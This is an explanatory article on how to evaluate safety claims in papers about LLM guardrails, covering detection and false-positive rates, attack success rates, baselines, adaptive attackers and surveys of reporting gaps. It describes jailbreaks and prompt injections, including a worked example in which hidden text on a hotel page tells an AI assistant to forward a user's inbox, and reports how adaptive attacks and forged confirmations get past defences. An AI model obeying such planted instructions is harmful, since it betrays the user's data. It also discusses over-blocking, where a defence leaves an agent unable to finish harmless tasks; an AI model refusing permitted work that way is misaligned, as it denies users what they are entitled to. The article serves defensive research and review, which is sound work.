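# Judging safety claims in papers on LLM guardrails: the numbers that go missing and what reviewers should ask for

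## What guardrails do and how their performance is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to reply to what a person types. A guardrail is a component outside the LLM that checks or changes its inputs, outputs or tool calls (the commands through which a model operates other software) to prevent harm. Guardrails are used in addition to training models to refuse harmful requests, and a company can add one to a model that it rents and cannot retrain. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

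Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack in this field. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will obey it. An applied guardrail paper proposes or deploys a guardrail for use in real applications. Only measurement can test its claim that the guardrail makes a system safer against threats like these.

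As of late 2026, much depends on these measurements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous requests and replies. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six weeks in that headline refers to a separate delay in pretraining the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Attackers are already misusing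 AI systems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recalls that suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations, a campaign the company reported in late 2025. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

### The main kinds, and one request passing through them

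An input filter examines the user's message before the model receives it. Some filters match keywords, some use a small trained classifier, and some use a second LLM to judge the message. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails with its own experiments, reports that keyword rules need little computing power and are easy to understand but tend to miss new attacks, while an LLM handles a wider range of attacks but needs far more computing power. An output filter examines the model's reply before the user gets it. It can check the harmful text itself, but it has to wait for the model to write that text, and when Wang and colleagues ran the same detector in both positions, the output version was always slower. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that sorts text into categories of hazard, can filter either inputs or outputs.

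A prompt-injection detector looks for planted instructions. It matters most for agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks through tools, because agents read much more than their users' messages. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of agent security, lists retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories among the inputs a guardrail should check.

Dialogue rules set the course a conversation may take. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains how they work in NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit. The software finds the stored example messages most similar to the user's new message, and an LLM uses them to identify the user's intent. If the developer has written a rule for that intent, the rule determines the next step; otherwise, the LLM proposes one. The reply can be prewritten or generated by the LLM.

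A tool-call checker examines an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The version in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows the call, blocks it or sends the agent corrective feedback, and it alerts a human when the agent runs out of retries. Content filters are a poor substitute. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file on a computer will vary with the surrounding text, although the deletion is irreversible in any context.

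A gateway combines several checks at one point on the network, between an agent and its tools. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it stands, and an agent's code can sometimes open a network connection directly. Any performance figure for a guardrail therefore covers only the traffic that reaches it. People can also switch a guardrail off. Anthropic had its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the filters' detection rate does not apply to those exchanges.

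Suppose an employee asks a company's travel assistant to book a hotel near the Lisbon office, within the company's price limit, and pastes in a passport number. The stages follow NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, with a gateway running the checks on tools. The input filter finds no attack and masks the passport number. The assistant looks up the travel policy, and a retrieval check, which vets fetched documents, passes the relevant paragraph to the model. The dialogue rules identify the request as a booking, and the company's rule for bookings is to show the price and wait for confirmation. The model proposes a hotel search, and the tool-call checker allows it.

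One of the returned hotel pages contains a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. The input filter ran several steps earlier, so the prompt-injection detector has to catch this line in the tool's response. If the detector misses it, the model may still ignore the instruction. If the model follows the instruction, it has to propose a tool call to send the emails, which the checker can block. An output filter then examines the assistant's reply to the employee. One guardrail's miss causes harm only if the model follows the instruction and every later check fails, so counts of misses and harms differ.

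### Four outcomes and the measures that come from them

In a hypothetical test, a single input filter screens 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests. It scores each one from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold, here 0.5.

| | Attacks (100) | Harmless requests (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 92 true negatives |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. The filter flagged 98 items and 90 of them were attacks, so precision is 90/98, about 92%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of attacks in the traffic, and would be much lower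 in a real service where attacks make up far less than half of the traffic.

None of these figures gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. To measure it, the tester has to send the attacks through the whole system and have a judge, either a person or another model, decide which of them worked. Suppose that without the filter, the model refuses 76 of the 100 attacks and the other 24 succeed. With the filter on, 10 attacks reach the model and 4 of those succeed, so the ASR falls from 24% to 4%.

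All of this holds at one threshold. Moving it changes every column:

| Setting | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | Detection rate | FPR | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 24% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 70 | 1 | 70% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 90 | 8 | 90% | 8% | 92% | 4% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 97 | 20 | 97% | 20% | 83% | 2% |

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter to explain that raising a threshold generally reduces both true and false positives. An operating point is a threshold together with the detection rate and FPR it produces, and whoever runs the filter has to choose one. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 in this test stops two more successful attacks and blocks twelve more harmless requests. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the attacks could do and what the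 harmless users were trying to do.

Readers need the figures as well as the names of a guardrail's settings. In Microsoft's Foundry service, a severity setting of Low flags content of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. The documentation calls Low the "least restrictive" setting and High the "most restrictive", which appears to be a mistake, since a filter set to Low must block more. A paper that reports only having run such a filter "on High" leaves readers unsure whether the filter was strict or lenient.

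An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why papers should include the no-filter row, which is easy to leave out. They ran nine attack methods against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with GPT-4o as the judge. One of the guardrails they tested was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, such as the gibberish that some automated attacks append to a prompt. With this filter, the average ASR was 23.9%, which a paper could present as a system that withstands three attacks in four. But the ASR with no guardrail was 23.7%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the model's own training. The filter let 95.8% of the attacks through, catching 38% of those with gibberish endings and none from the other eight methods. The model is old by now and the figures are weak evidence about current filters, but measuring what a filter adds still requires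 comparing the ASR with and without it.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the FPR at every threshold, summarizes a detector's performance in one number between 0 and 1. According to the same Google course, it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item, so a detector with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. A company cannot tell from a high AUC how many of its customers the filter will block at the threshold it uses.

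A baseline is a simpler or existing alternative that a paper compares its guardrail with. The most basic baseline is having no guardrail. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. If a gateway combines a keyword list with an LLM, running it without the LLM shows whether the LLM improves the results enough to justify the extra compute.

### Three ways for the evidence to fall short

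The following faults need separate names because each calls for a different request to the authors. Finding out how often each one occurs would require surveys of the literature.

An unquantified claim is a statement that a guardrail makes a system safer, made without the measurement needed to test it. Papers that make such claims describe the architecture, perhaps show a few prompts that the guardrail blocked, and conclude that the system is now safer. The blocked prompts show that the guardrail can stop some prompts, but not how often it does. A reviewer should first check the appendices, where authors who are short of pages often put their results, and ask for a test if none is reported there.

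Other papers report a number without the second number needed to interpret it. A detection rate should come with the FPR at the same threshold, because a filter that flags every message has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. Similarly, an ASR should come with the ASR of the same model without the guardrail, and precision should come with the base rate. Zhang and colleagues give both detection rate and FPR in a single sentence. Their method, self-assessment, has Anthropic's Claude model rate the safety of each conversation just after replying, which makes it closely related to a guardrail, since the model does the checking itself. They report that it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. When a paper leaves out the second number, reviewers can ask for it, and the authors may well already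 have it.

The hardest fault to spot is a number that is reported with its companion figure but measures something other than what the paper claims. Wang and colleagues report a pass rate for each guardrail alongside the ASR. For an input filter, the pass rate is the share of malicious requests that the filter lets in. For an output filter, it is the share of attacks in which the filter fails to catch a harmful reply. GuardReasoner, a filter that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, has a pass rate of 28.0% on inputs and 14.1% on outputs, so it looks twice as good as an output filter. But its ASR is 13.5% as an input filter and 14.1% as an output filter, which is no improvement. When the model itself refuses an attack, an output filter has no harmful reply to miss, so the refusal lowers the filter's pass rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that overlap with the model's refusals is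 the likely reason the lower pass rate does not bring a lower ASR. A paper that claimed better protection from the pass rate alone would be relying on the wrong measure.

A sound figure can also become misleading when someone else repeats it. The 78% for self-assessment measures agreement with a stronger classifier, as Zhang and colleagues say. If a later paper cited it as the share of misuse that the method catches, that would be a different claim, because the figure leaves out misuse that both the method and the classifier miss.

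## What surveys of the literature find missing

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that takes a large set of guardrail papers and counts how many omit the false-positive rate, the no-guardrail baseline or any safety measurement at all. Wang and colleagues come closest in subject, but they classify jailbreak guardrails and test a selection themselves rather than count what other papers report. The available counts come from neighbouring fields: defences for systems that retrieve documents, LLM security in general, agent security, and health-care chatbots.

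Security researchers began counting faults of this kind before LLMs were widely used. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls in the use of machine learning and found at least three in every paper. Two of the pitfalls bear directly on guardrails. One is an inappropriate baseline, where researchers compare their method with nothing, or only with near-copies of itself. The other is an inappropriate performance measure, which ignores conditions of use such as the rarity of attacks or the need for few false alarms. Arp and colleagues illustrate this second pitfall with artificial data in which one class outnumbers the other by a hundred to one. A plot of the detection rate against the false positive rate makes the detector look excellent, but its precision is too low for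 many security uses.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did the same for LLMs, with nine pitfalls of their own. They covered all 72 LLM-centred papers they found at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, then compared their judgments. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the instances. About half of the papers study the security of LLMs themselves, while the rest use LLMs for other work, such as finding flaws in software. The nine pitfalls don't include missing FPRs or baselines, so the best evidence on those comes from a newer and larger survey.

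### A survey of 118 defence papers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed defences for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. A company can use it to have a model answer from the company's own files without retraining the model. But the model may repeat private passages to someone who should not see them, and an attacker who can add documents to the collection can plant false information or a prompt injection. Defences include permission checks, filters on the retrieved passages and filters that remove names from the reply, all of which fit the definition of a guardrail. Other defences, such as watermarks that let an owner prove afterwards that someone used a collection, do not fit it.

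Liu and colleagues searched a preprint server, a general index of research and an archive of computational-linguistics papers, up to July 17, 2026. After removing duplicates, they had 8,978 records. They screened titles and abstracts, which left 925 candidates, and obtained the full text of 824, of which 112 qualified. They then rechecked a sample of 1,200 excluded records and found six more, bringing the total to 118. From that sample, they estimate that about 27 of all the excluded records qualify, with an interval of 6 to 318. Of the 118 papers, 99 date from 2025 or 2026, and 88 are preprints.

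Liu and colleagues included a paper only if it intervened in a RAG system and reported a measured result for protection or for tracing sources. They listed untested proposals separately. Because all 118 included papers report measurements, the survey cannot show how common unquantified claims are.

Thirty-two annotators did the coding. Two of them coded each paper, and a third person settled any disagreement. Among other things, they rated eight aspects of each paper's method as raising low, some or high concern. Liu and colleagues measure the annotators' agreement with kappa (κ), a score that is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the main question, what kind of outcome a paper measures, the first two coders agreed on 89.8% of papers. Chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 23%, so

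κ = (0.898 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234) = 0.867.

For the ratings of method, κ was 0.897 on uncertainty, 0.857 on adaptive testing, 0.826 on comparators and ablations, and 0.718 on the independence of the evaluation. These values are high for judgments of this sort, but they may be somewhat too high because Liu and colleagues reconstructed them from a log of disagreements and counted every pair without an entry as agreement. The coders agreed less on whether a paper belonged in the survey (κ = 0.642).

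| Finding | Papers out of 118 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors report that their defence improves protection | 108 | 92% |
| High concern over uncertainty | 72 | 61% |
| Low concern over adaptive testing | 48 | 41% |
| Attacker makes no queries | 25 | 21% |
| Attacker makes one query | 51 | 43% |
| Attacker makes several queries, fixed in advance | 31 | 26% |
| Attacker makes several queries and learns from the replies | 11 | 9% |
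| Low concern over independence of the evaluation | 1 | 1% |
| Low concern over comparators and ablations | 112 | 95% |

### Uncertainty, adaptive attackers and independence

The 72 papers that raise high concern over uncertainty give single figures and do not report confidence intervals, variation between repeated runs or statistical tests. Readers cannot tell whether a small advantage over a competing defence is real or due to chance. This omission is also common in articles on AI benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 such articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The two reviews used different criteria, so the percentages do not show which literature is worse.

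Only 11 papers let the attacker learn from the system's replies over several queries, yet 48 earned a rating of low concern for adaptive testing. The gap is possible because an attacker can adapt without querying the system. For example, someone who knows how a filter scores documents can write a poisoned document that scores well. The low-concern rating went to 51% of the 47 papers on poisoning, prompt injection and source tracing, and to about a third of the other 71. Prompt-injection defences belong to the better-tested group, so a reviewer should not assume that a paper on one lacks adaptive tests.

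Two reviews of agent security also describe adaptive tests of defences as scarce. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls them rare, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists limited adaptive evaluation among the obstacles to comparing studies. These reviews add some support from outside RAG, but neither gives a count of how often such tests are missing.

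The papers did worst on independence, where one was rated low concern, 109 some concern and eight high concern. Authors nearly always test their own defence against attacks they have implemented themselves. An author who implements an attack carelessly will unintentionally make the defence look better than it is. This is hard to fix before publication, and it would be unfair to reject a paper for it. Authors can at least make the test easy for others to repeat. The papers did better on this, and none of the 118 raised high concern over the availability of code and data.

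Liu and colleagues think these weaknesses explain why 92% of papers report success, since authors mostly test their own defences against attackers who do not adapt, on datasets that contain little worth protecting. The survey does not establish this, though it is plausible. If weak attackers were the main explanation, papers on poisoning and injection should report fewer successes, because they have the most adaptive testing. But between 94% and 96% of them report success, much the same as for permission checks and watermarks. Researchers may simply not write up defences that fail. A defence can also "improve protection" while still letting many attacks through.

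Success is less common in the papers that examine the text a user receives. Seven of the eight papers that check whether the reply copies protected wording report an improvement, compared with three of the six that check for leaked personal details such as names and phone numbers. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in five of these fourteen papers. The sample is small, but it suggests that a paper's result depends at least as much on which outcome it measures as on how strong the attacker is.

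### Baselines are usually there

Missing baselines are far from the most common gap in the sample. Of the 118 papers, 95% raise low concern about comparators and ablations, so reviewers can usually expect to find a comparison, at least in papers that contain measurements.

Some of these comparisons do not favour the proposed system. One paper in the survey proposes an AI filter that decides which documents an employee's role permits them to see. In the paper's own comparison, the AI filter scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, while a simple fixed filter scored between 0.93 and 0.94.

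A paper rated as low concern can still contain an uninformative comparison. In an experiment on clinical notes, another team in the survey measured how well an attacker could reconstruct deleted text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the attack scored only 0.009 against the unprotected system, because the attacker's software handled medical language poorly. The team was right to include this no-defence baseline, but the attack left almost nothing for a defence to prevent. To see whether a baseline leaves room for improvement, a reviewer has to read its score as well as confirm that it exists.

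The contrast with the older concern about baselines in Arp and colleagues' list may reflect a change in practice, a difference between fields or a difference in criteria. Comparing the two surveys cannot show which, because they used different definitions and samples. The finding also depends on including only papers that measured protection, since researchers who measure it have probably thought about what to compare it with.

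### Outcomes that do not match the claim

Liu and colleagues arranged their survey around what each paper measures, because papers that all claim "protection" measure quite different events. Only 21 of the 118 papers (17.8%) mainly measure whether protected content reaches a user or whether an attacker can reconstruct it. Many of the others have no reason to measure this, such as those on defences against poisoned documents, but the omission is a problem when a paper's claim concerns secrecy or copying. Fifteen papers deal with copyright or the ownership of a dataset. Eleven of them mainly measure whether an owner can detect that someone used the collection, which is useful in court but does not stop the copying. None of the fifteen mainly measures whether the system reproduces the protected wording.

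Attack success rates and similar scores appear in 61 of the papers, more than any other kind of measure, but the papers define a successful attack differently. Some count attacks that extract personal data, while others count attacks that make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker. A system could score 0% on false answers and still reveal confidential files to anyone who asks. Liu and colleagues' own experiment shows that the distinction matters in practice, because a filter stopped word-for-word copying but not the recovery of facts.

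The choice of test data can also weaken a result. The three most popular datasets in the survey are general question-answering collections, which appear in 35, 31 and 28 papers. The most popular source of sensitive text, a collection of emails from Enron, appears in 12. A privacy filter tested on encyclopedia articles may leak little because the articles contain few secrets.

### No count of missing false-positive rates

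Reviewers of guardrails need the false-positive rate (FPR) more than any other figure, and it is the one on which the surveys provide the least information. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers on agent security, 18 of them on defences, by the part of the system at risk and by how long an attack takes to unfold. This shows which kinds of threat lack published defences, but not how many papers report an FPR.

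Liu and colleagues did not include false positives among their eight aspects of method. The closest is a combined rating for usefulness and harms, which could cover anything from blocked requests to worse answers. Their list of results does show how a good figure can make a missing FPR easy to overlook. The entry for a tourist chatbot in Hsinchu, Taiwan, gives a precision of 1.00 and a detection rate of 0.45 over 674 attacks. Accuracy is also 0.45, as it would be if every test item were an attack. Precision in such a test is necessarily 1.00, because there are no harmless messages to flag by mistake. The entry does not show whether the chatbot's developers tested harmless questions separately. Only the full paper could settle that, and a reviewer who relied on the summary might wrongly accuse them of omitting such a test.

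### Judges, prompts and model versions

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, examined who judged the systems' answers in 157 studies of RAG in health care, found through searches up to May 14, 2026. One reviewer recorded the data, and another checked every entry against the full text. People rated the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those (27.7%) reported how well the raters agreed. Another LLM acted as judge in 41 studies, and only 15 of those (36.6%) reported any measure to control the judge's biases.

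Some of the other 68 teams may have calculated agreement without reporting it. Evertz and colleagues found a similar problem in security research, on a smaller scale. They judged that 15 of the 72 papers they reviewed used, or probably used, unchecked LLM labels for at least part of the work. Authors were comparatively open about this, discussing it in nine of the 15 papers.

Far fewer papers reported a more basic detail, the exact version of the model used. Evertz and colleagues could not identify it in 53 of the 72 papers, and in another nine the details were partly missing. None of these papers discussed the problem. To show how it can affect a result, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment that used an LLM to detect hateful posts and named the model only as GPT-4. One version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts, and a later version found 41%. Precision rose from 87%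 to 96%. The models are old now, but any guardrail that uses an LLM to judge messages can change in the same way when its supplier updates the model. If a paper names only the product, readers cannot tell which detection rate they would get.

When an LLM acts as the filter, its instructions largely determine what it blocks. Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026), in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, checked how fully studies of cancer chatbots reported their prompts. Complete reporting required the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user prompts and a description of the model's settings. Of the eight studies in their review, five supplied only some of these and three supplied none.

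None of the eight studies reported its prompts in full, but eight are too few to support a general rate. Even if they were a random sample from a larger literature, the result would be compatible with up to about 37% of that literature reporting its prompts in full. The review is more useful as a set of examples. Two of the chatbots had an automatic escalation system that gave users emergency contacts or connected them to outside help in a crisis. Such a system is close to a guardrail, and its value depends on how many crises it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the studies did not evaluate their safety measures systematically.

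### Papers that measure no safety outcome

Zhao and colleagues also found that 45 of 157 studies (28.7%) formally evaluated safety. This does not mean that seven in ten health-care papers assert safety without evidence, because the review included any health-care RAG system with at least one kind of evaluation. A study of how well a system retrieves clinical guidelines, for example, may never mention safety, in which case it doesn't need to report a safety figure. To estimate the share of safety claims that are unquantified, the denominator would have to be the number of papers that claim their system is safe or safer, which Zhao and colleagues did not count.

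Even when a study evaluates safety, the tests may be far from clinical use. In 140 of the 157 studies (89.2%), all testing took place offline, for instance on stored questions. The other 17 tested the system in or near a clinical workflow or in deployment. Offline testing is a reasonable first step, since nobody should try out an unproven filter on patients, but it means that most of these studies have no evidence on how real users phrase their questions or how often a warning interrupts a nurse who has asked something harmless.

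Three of the eight cancer-chatbot studies reported neither safety risks nor ways to reduce them. In agent security, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* counts seven studies with defence experiments among the 22 it reviews. Many papers in that field describe attacks and have no defence to test, so 22 may be too large a denominator for judging how often defences are tested.

### From these samples to guardrail papers

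The papers in the RAG survey only partly overlap with the literature on applied guardrails. Of the survey's 118 papers, 83 aim at least partly to prevent harm, and 39 act on the model's output after it is written, as an output filter would. The survey leaves out jailbreak filters for ordinary chatbots and tool-call checkers for agents that don't use retrieval. The 118 papers are therefore not a random sample of guardrail papers. Treating them as one would give the 61% with high concern over uncertainty a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but that margin would not account for the difference between the two literatures.

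Each survey also used its own quality filter. Evertz and colleagues and Arp and colleagues took papers from leading conferences, where reviewers had already rejected most submissions. Chu required older preprints to have at least 20 citations. The conference papers show that these pitfalls are not confined to obscure work. Less selective venues are not necessarily worse on every point, and nobody has compared them for guardrails. All of these samples largely leave out company blog posts and product documentation, where many guardrails first appear.

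The counts can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but they don't show what the particular paper under review omits. On this evidence, it makes sense to check early for confidence intervals, the exact model version, and tests with an attacker who can try again after a refusal. A baseline is more likely to be present, though it may not be a good one.

A direct census of how papers report their guardrails would be feasible. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) used an LLM to extract the attack methods from 932 papers on LLM security, but it did not record how guardrails were reported. The census would cover papers that claim an improvement in safety, including those with no measurements. For each one, an LLM would record whether the authors give an FPR at the same threshold as the detection rate, an ASR with and without the guardrail, and a test against an attacker who adapts. Two people would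 need to check a sample of the LLM's entries against the full papers and appendices, because an LLM that overlooks an appendix would record omissions that are not there.

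## Deciding what the paper claims and what would show it

A reviewer's first step is to work out what kind of claim the paper makes, because that determines what evidence to ask for. Claims about guardrails come in five kinds.

| Claim | Typical wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The authors propose a design | "The gateway checks every tool call against a policy" | A description precise enough to build from and criticise |
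| A component detects something | "The filter detects prompt injections" | Detection rate and FPR at the same threshold, on a described set of attacks and harmless items |
| The guardrail beats an alternative | "Our filter outperforms a keyword list" | Results for both on the same model, attacks and harmless requests |
| The deployed system is safer | "The firewall protects customers" | Harmful outcomes in the whole system, with and without the guardrail, in realistic use |
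| The guardrail guarantees a property | "The agent cannot pay anyone without approval" | A proof, or a mechanism that the attacker cannot influence, with its assumptions stated |

Authors often make their broadest claims in the abstract and conclusion, so those are good places to start. One sentence can contain more than one claim. For example, "Our firewall detects injections and keeps customers safe" is a claim about detection and a claim about deployment, and a detection rate supports only the first. For every claim except a design proposal, it helps to note which result in the paper would have been different if the claim were false. If there is no such result, the claim is unquantified.

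### Matching the evidence to the claim

A detection claim can be narrow and still worth making. The detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives each input an anomaly score and flags those above a threshold. The paper tests two models, with the detector on, against an existing adaptive attack. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with one model and 47 of 50 with the other, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper therefore claims only to detect new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting their attacks, and it expressly disclaims robustness against attackers who know about the detector. A company might well need that robustness before installing the detector, but a reviewer should not fault the paper for not proving it.

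A defence can be better than none and still leave the model unsafe. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports results on 100 harmful requests. Fixed attacks succeeded on 33 of them with no defence and on 11 with the layered defence. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 72 with no defence and on 48 with the layered defence. These results support a claim that the layered defence is better than none, but not that it makes the model safe. A claim that one defence is better than another also needs to name the measure. The layered defence had the lowest attack success, but a simpler defence called a self-reminder lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each point of extra false refusals, compared with 2.9 points for the layered one.

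Claims about deployed systems need evidence from the setting where people will use them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a survey of AI safeguards for young people, borrows the safety researcher Leveson's point that a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still be unsafe if they designed or tested it for a different context. The young people a filter protects may also try to get around it, but none of the papers in the survey evaluated a safeguard after its users had had a chance to adapt to it.

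One successful attack proves that harm remains possible. No number of blocked attacks on one component can prove that the whole system is safe, because safety also depends on the tools the system can use and the traffic that bypasses the filter. A single successful attack therefore refutes a guarantee of safety, but reviewers go too far if they treat it as refuting a claim that the guardrail made harm less frequent.

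Impossibility theorems can be misused in the same way. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) contains a result about guardrails that make infinitely many errors. It states that this result sets no minimum for the average error rate and does not determine how likely a successful attack is or how much damage it would do. A measured, useful reduction in harm is therefore consistent with the theorem, which gives no reason to dismiss it. The paper also distinguishes establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application. If a paper claims both, a reviewer should ask for both.

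A perfect score in a test is not a guarantee either. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested two pairs of defences on an agent that could send money and email, delete files and post comments. The attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time with no defence and never succeeded with either pair.

One pair was a gate that blocks risky actions unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and a checker that restricts what an approved action can touch. With this pair, the agent completed all 20 harmless tasks. With the other pair, a warning in the model's instructions and a keyword filter, it completed none of them. The second pair's attack success rate (ASR) of zero depended on how the model happened to behave when warned. On two harder testbeds the ASR rose to 1.9% and then 6.2%, although the 6.2% comes from only 16 cases.

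Yin built both pairs, and it is easy to outperform an agent that can no longer do its job. The distinction is still useful because reviewers can use it to examine the assumptions behind a zero ASR. The gate works only if attackers cannot write to the platform's record. Yin cites a similar gate whose ASR rose from zero to 8.8% when 10% of the confirmations were forged. Even the better pair let through 0.5% of attacks on a standard set of banking tasks, because of a password weakness that Yin discloses as outside the guarantee's scope.

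### The Generative Application Firewall

In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), who all work at NeuralTrust, a company that markets an AI gateway, published a design for a single checkpoint between users and an LLM application. The idea comes from web application firewalls, which inspect web traffic for known attack patterns. The design has five layers. The network layer limits how fast requests arrive, and the access layer checks who is making a request and what they may do. The syntactic layer looks for malformed or disguised input. The semantic layer handles attacks that are visible in a single message, and the context layer handles attacks that build up over a conversation.

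One of the paper's tables assigns attacks to layers. For example, it assigns floods of prompts to the network layer and Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates over several turns, to the context layer. Dividing responsibilities this way is part of the design, but the paper also captions the table as a summary of "Attack Detection Capabilities" and states that each layer can detect the attacks listed for it. That is an empirical claim, and the paper gives neither a detection rate nor an FPR for any layer.

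The paper also defines the delay that the firewall adds:

Δ = p95(t with GAF) − p95(t baseline)

Here t is the time from the user's submission to the start of the model's output, and p95 is the time within which 95% of requests reach that point. The paper reports no values for these, but to take an invented example, if 95% of replies began within 1.2 seconds with the firewall and within 0.9 seconds without it, Δ would be 0.3 seconds. The firewall is also supposed to check, redact and cut off text while the model writes, but Δ excludes any delay from that work because t ends when the output begins.

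Sorting the paper's main statements gives the following result.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What the paper measured |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall sits between users and the application and can block, redact, redirect or raise an alert | Design | Nothing, and it did not need to |
| Implementers should guarantee that an interrupted reply ends cleanly | Design, despite the word "guarantee" | Nothing, and it did not need to |
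| Each layer can detect the attacks assigned to it | Detection | Nothing |
| Existing filters, data masking and guardrails together give less protection than web applications normally have | Comparison | Nothing |
| A dedicated layer of this kind "enables comprehensive mitigation" | Safer deployed system | Nothing |

The paper contains no experiments. Eight outside experts endorse it, which may support the design but cannot replace a measurement.

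*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, records 660 links between a safeguard and an attack it is supposed to counter. It rates the protection as strong, partial or limited only if someone has tested that safeguard against that attack, and codes the rest as "not evaluated". By this rule, every entry in the firewall's table of attacks is "not evaluated", though the layers may still work well.

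Vendrell Farreny and colleagues know what evidence their claims need. They tell organisations that adopt the design to test it with single-turn and multi-turn attacks, to report precision, recall and false-positive rates, and to measure the delay in normal use and under attack. The five-star rating that goes with this advice is the weak point. Each star stands for "full coverage" of one layer, but they do not say what detection rate counts as full. A vendor could therefore install five layers and award itself five stars even if the layers blocked very few attacks.

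### Should anyone publish a design without experiments?

There is a reasonable case for publishing an architecture before testing it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues argue that companies have deployed generative AI faster than the field has developed shared terms and architectures, and a paper that supplies them can be useful before anyone has built the system. Publishing early also lets other people find flaws in a design while they are still easy to fix. An experiment would test only one implementation of the architecture, with particular classifiers and settings, so a poor result might be weak evidence against the architecture itself.

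The main argument against accepting a safeguard on the strength of its reasoning alone is that plausible designs often fail. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven safeguards against an attacker who writes fluent prompts. With no safeguard, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%. One of the seven, a guard model, blocked almost all the attacks. Five of the other six, though presumably proposed for sensible reasons, left the success rate inside that interval, so the test could not distinguish them from having no safeguard.

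This is a strong argument against claiming an effect without a test, but a much weaker one against publishing the design, because authors can describe a design and say plainly that they do not know whether it works. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a conceptual paper on what should count as AI safety, does something close to this. It says its claim "concerns definition rather than effectiveness" and leaves effectiveness open as an empirical question. A reviewer may disagree with the definition but has no grounds for demanding an attack success rate.

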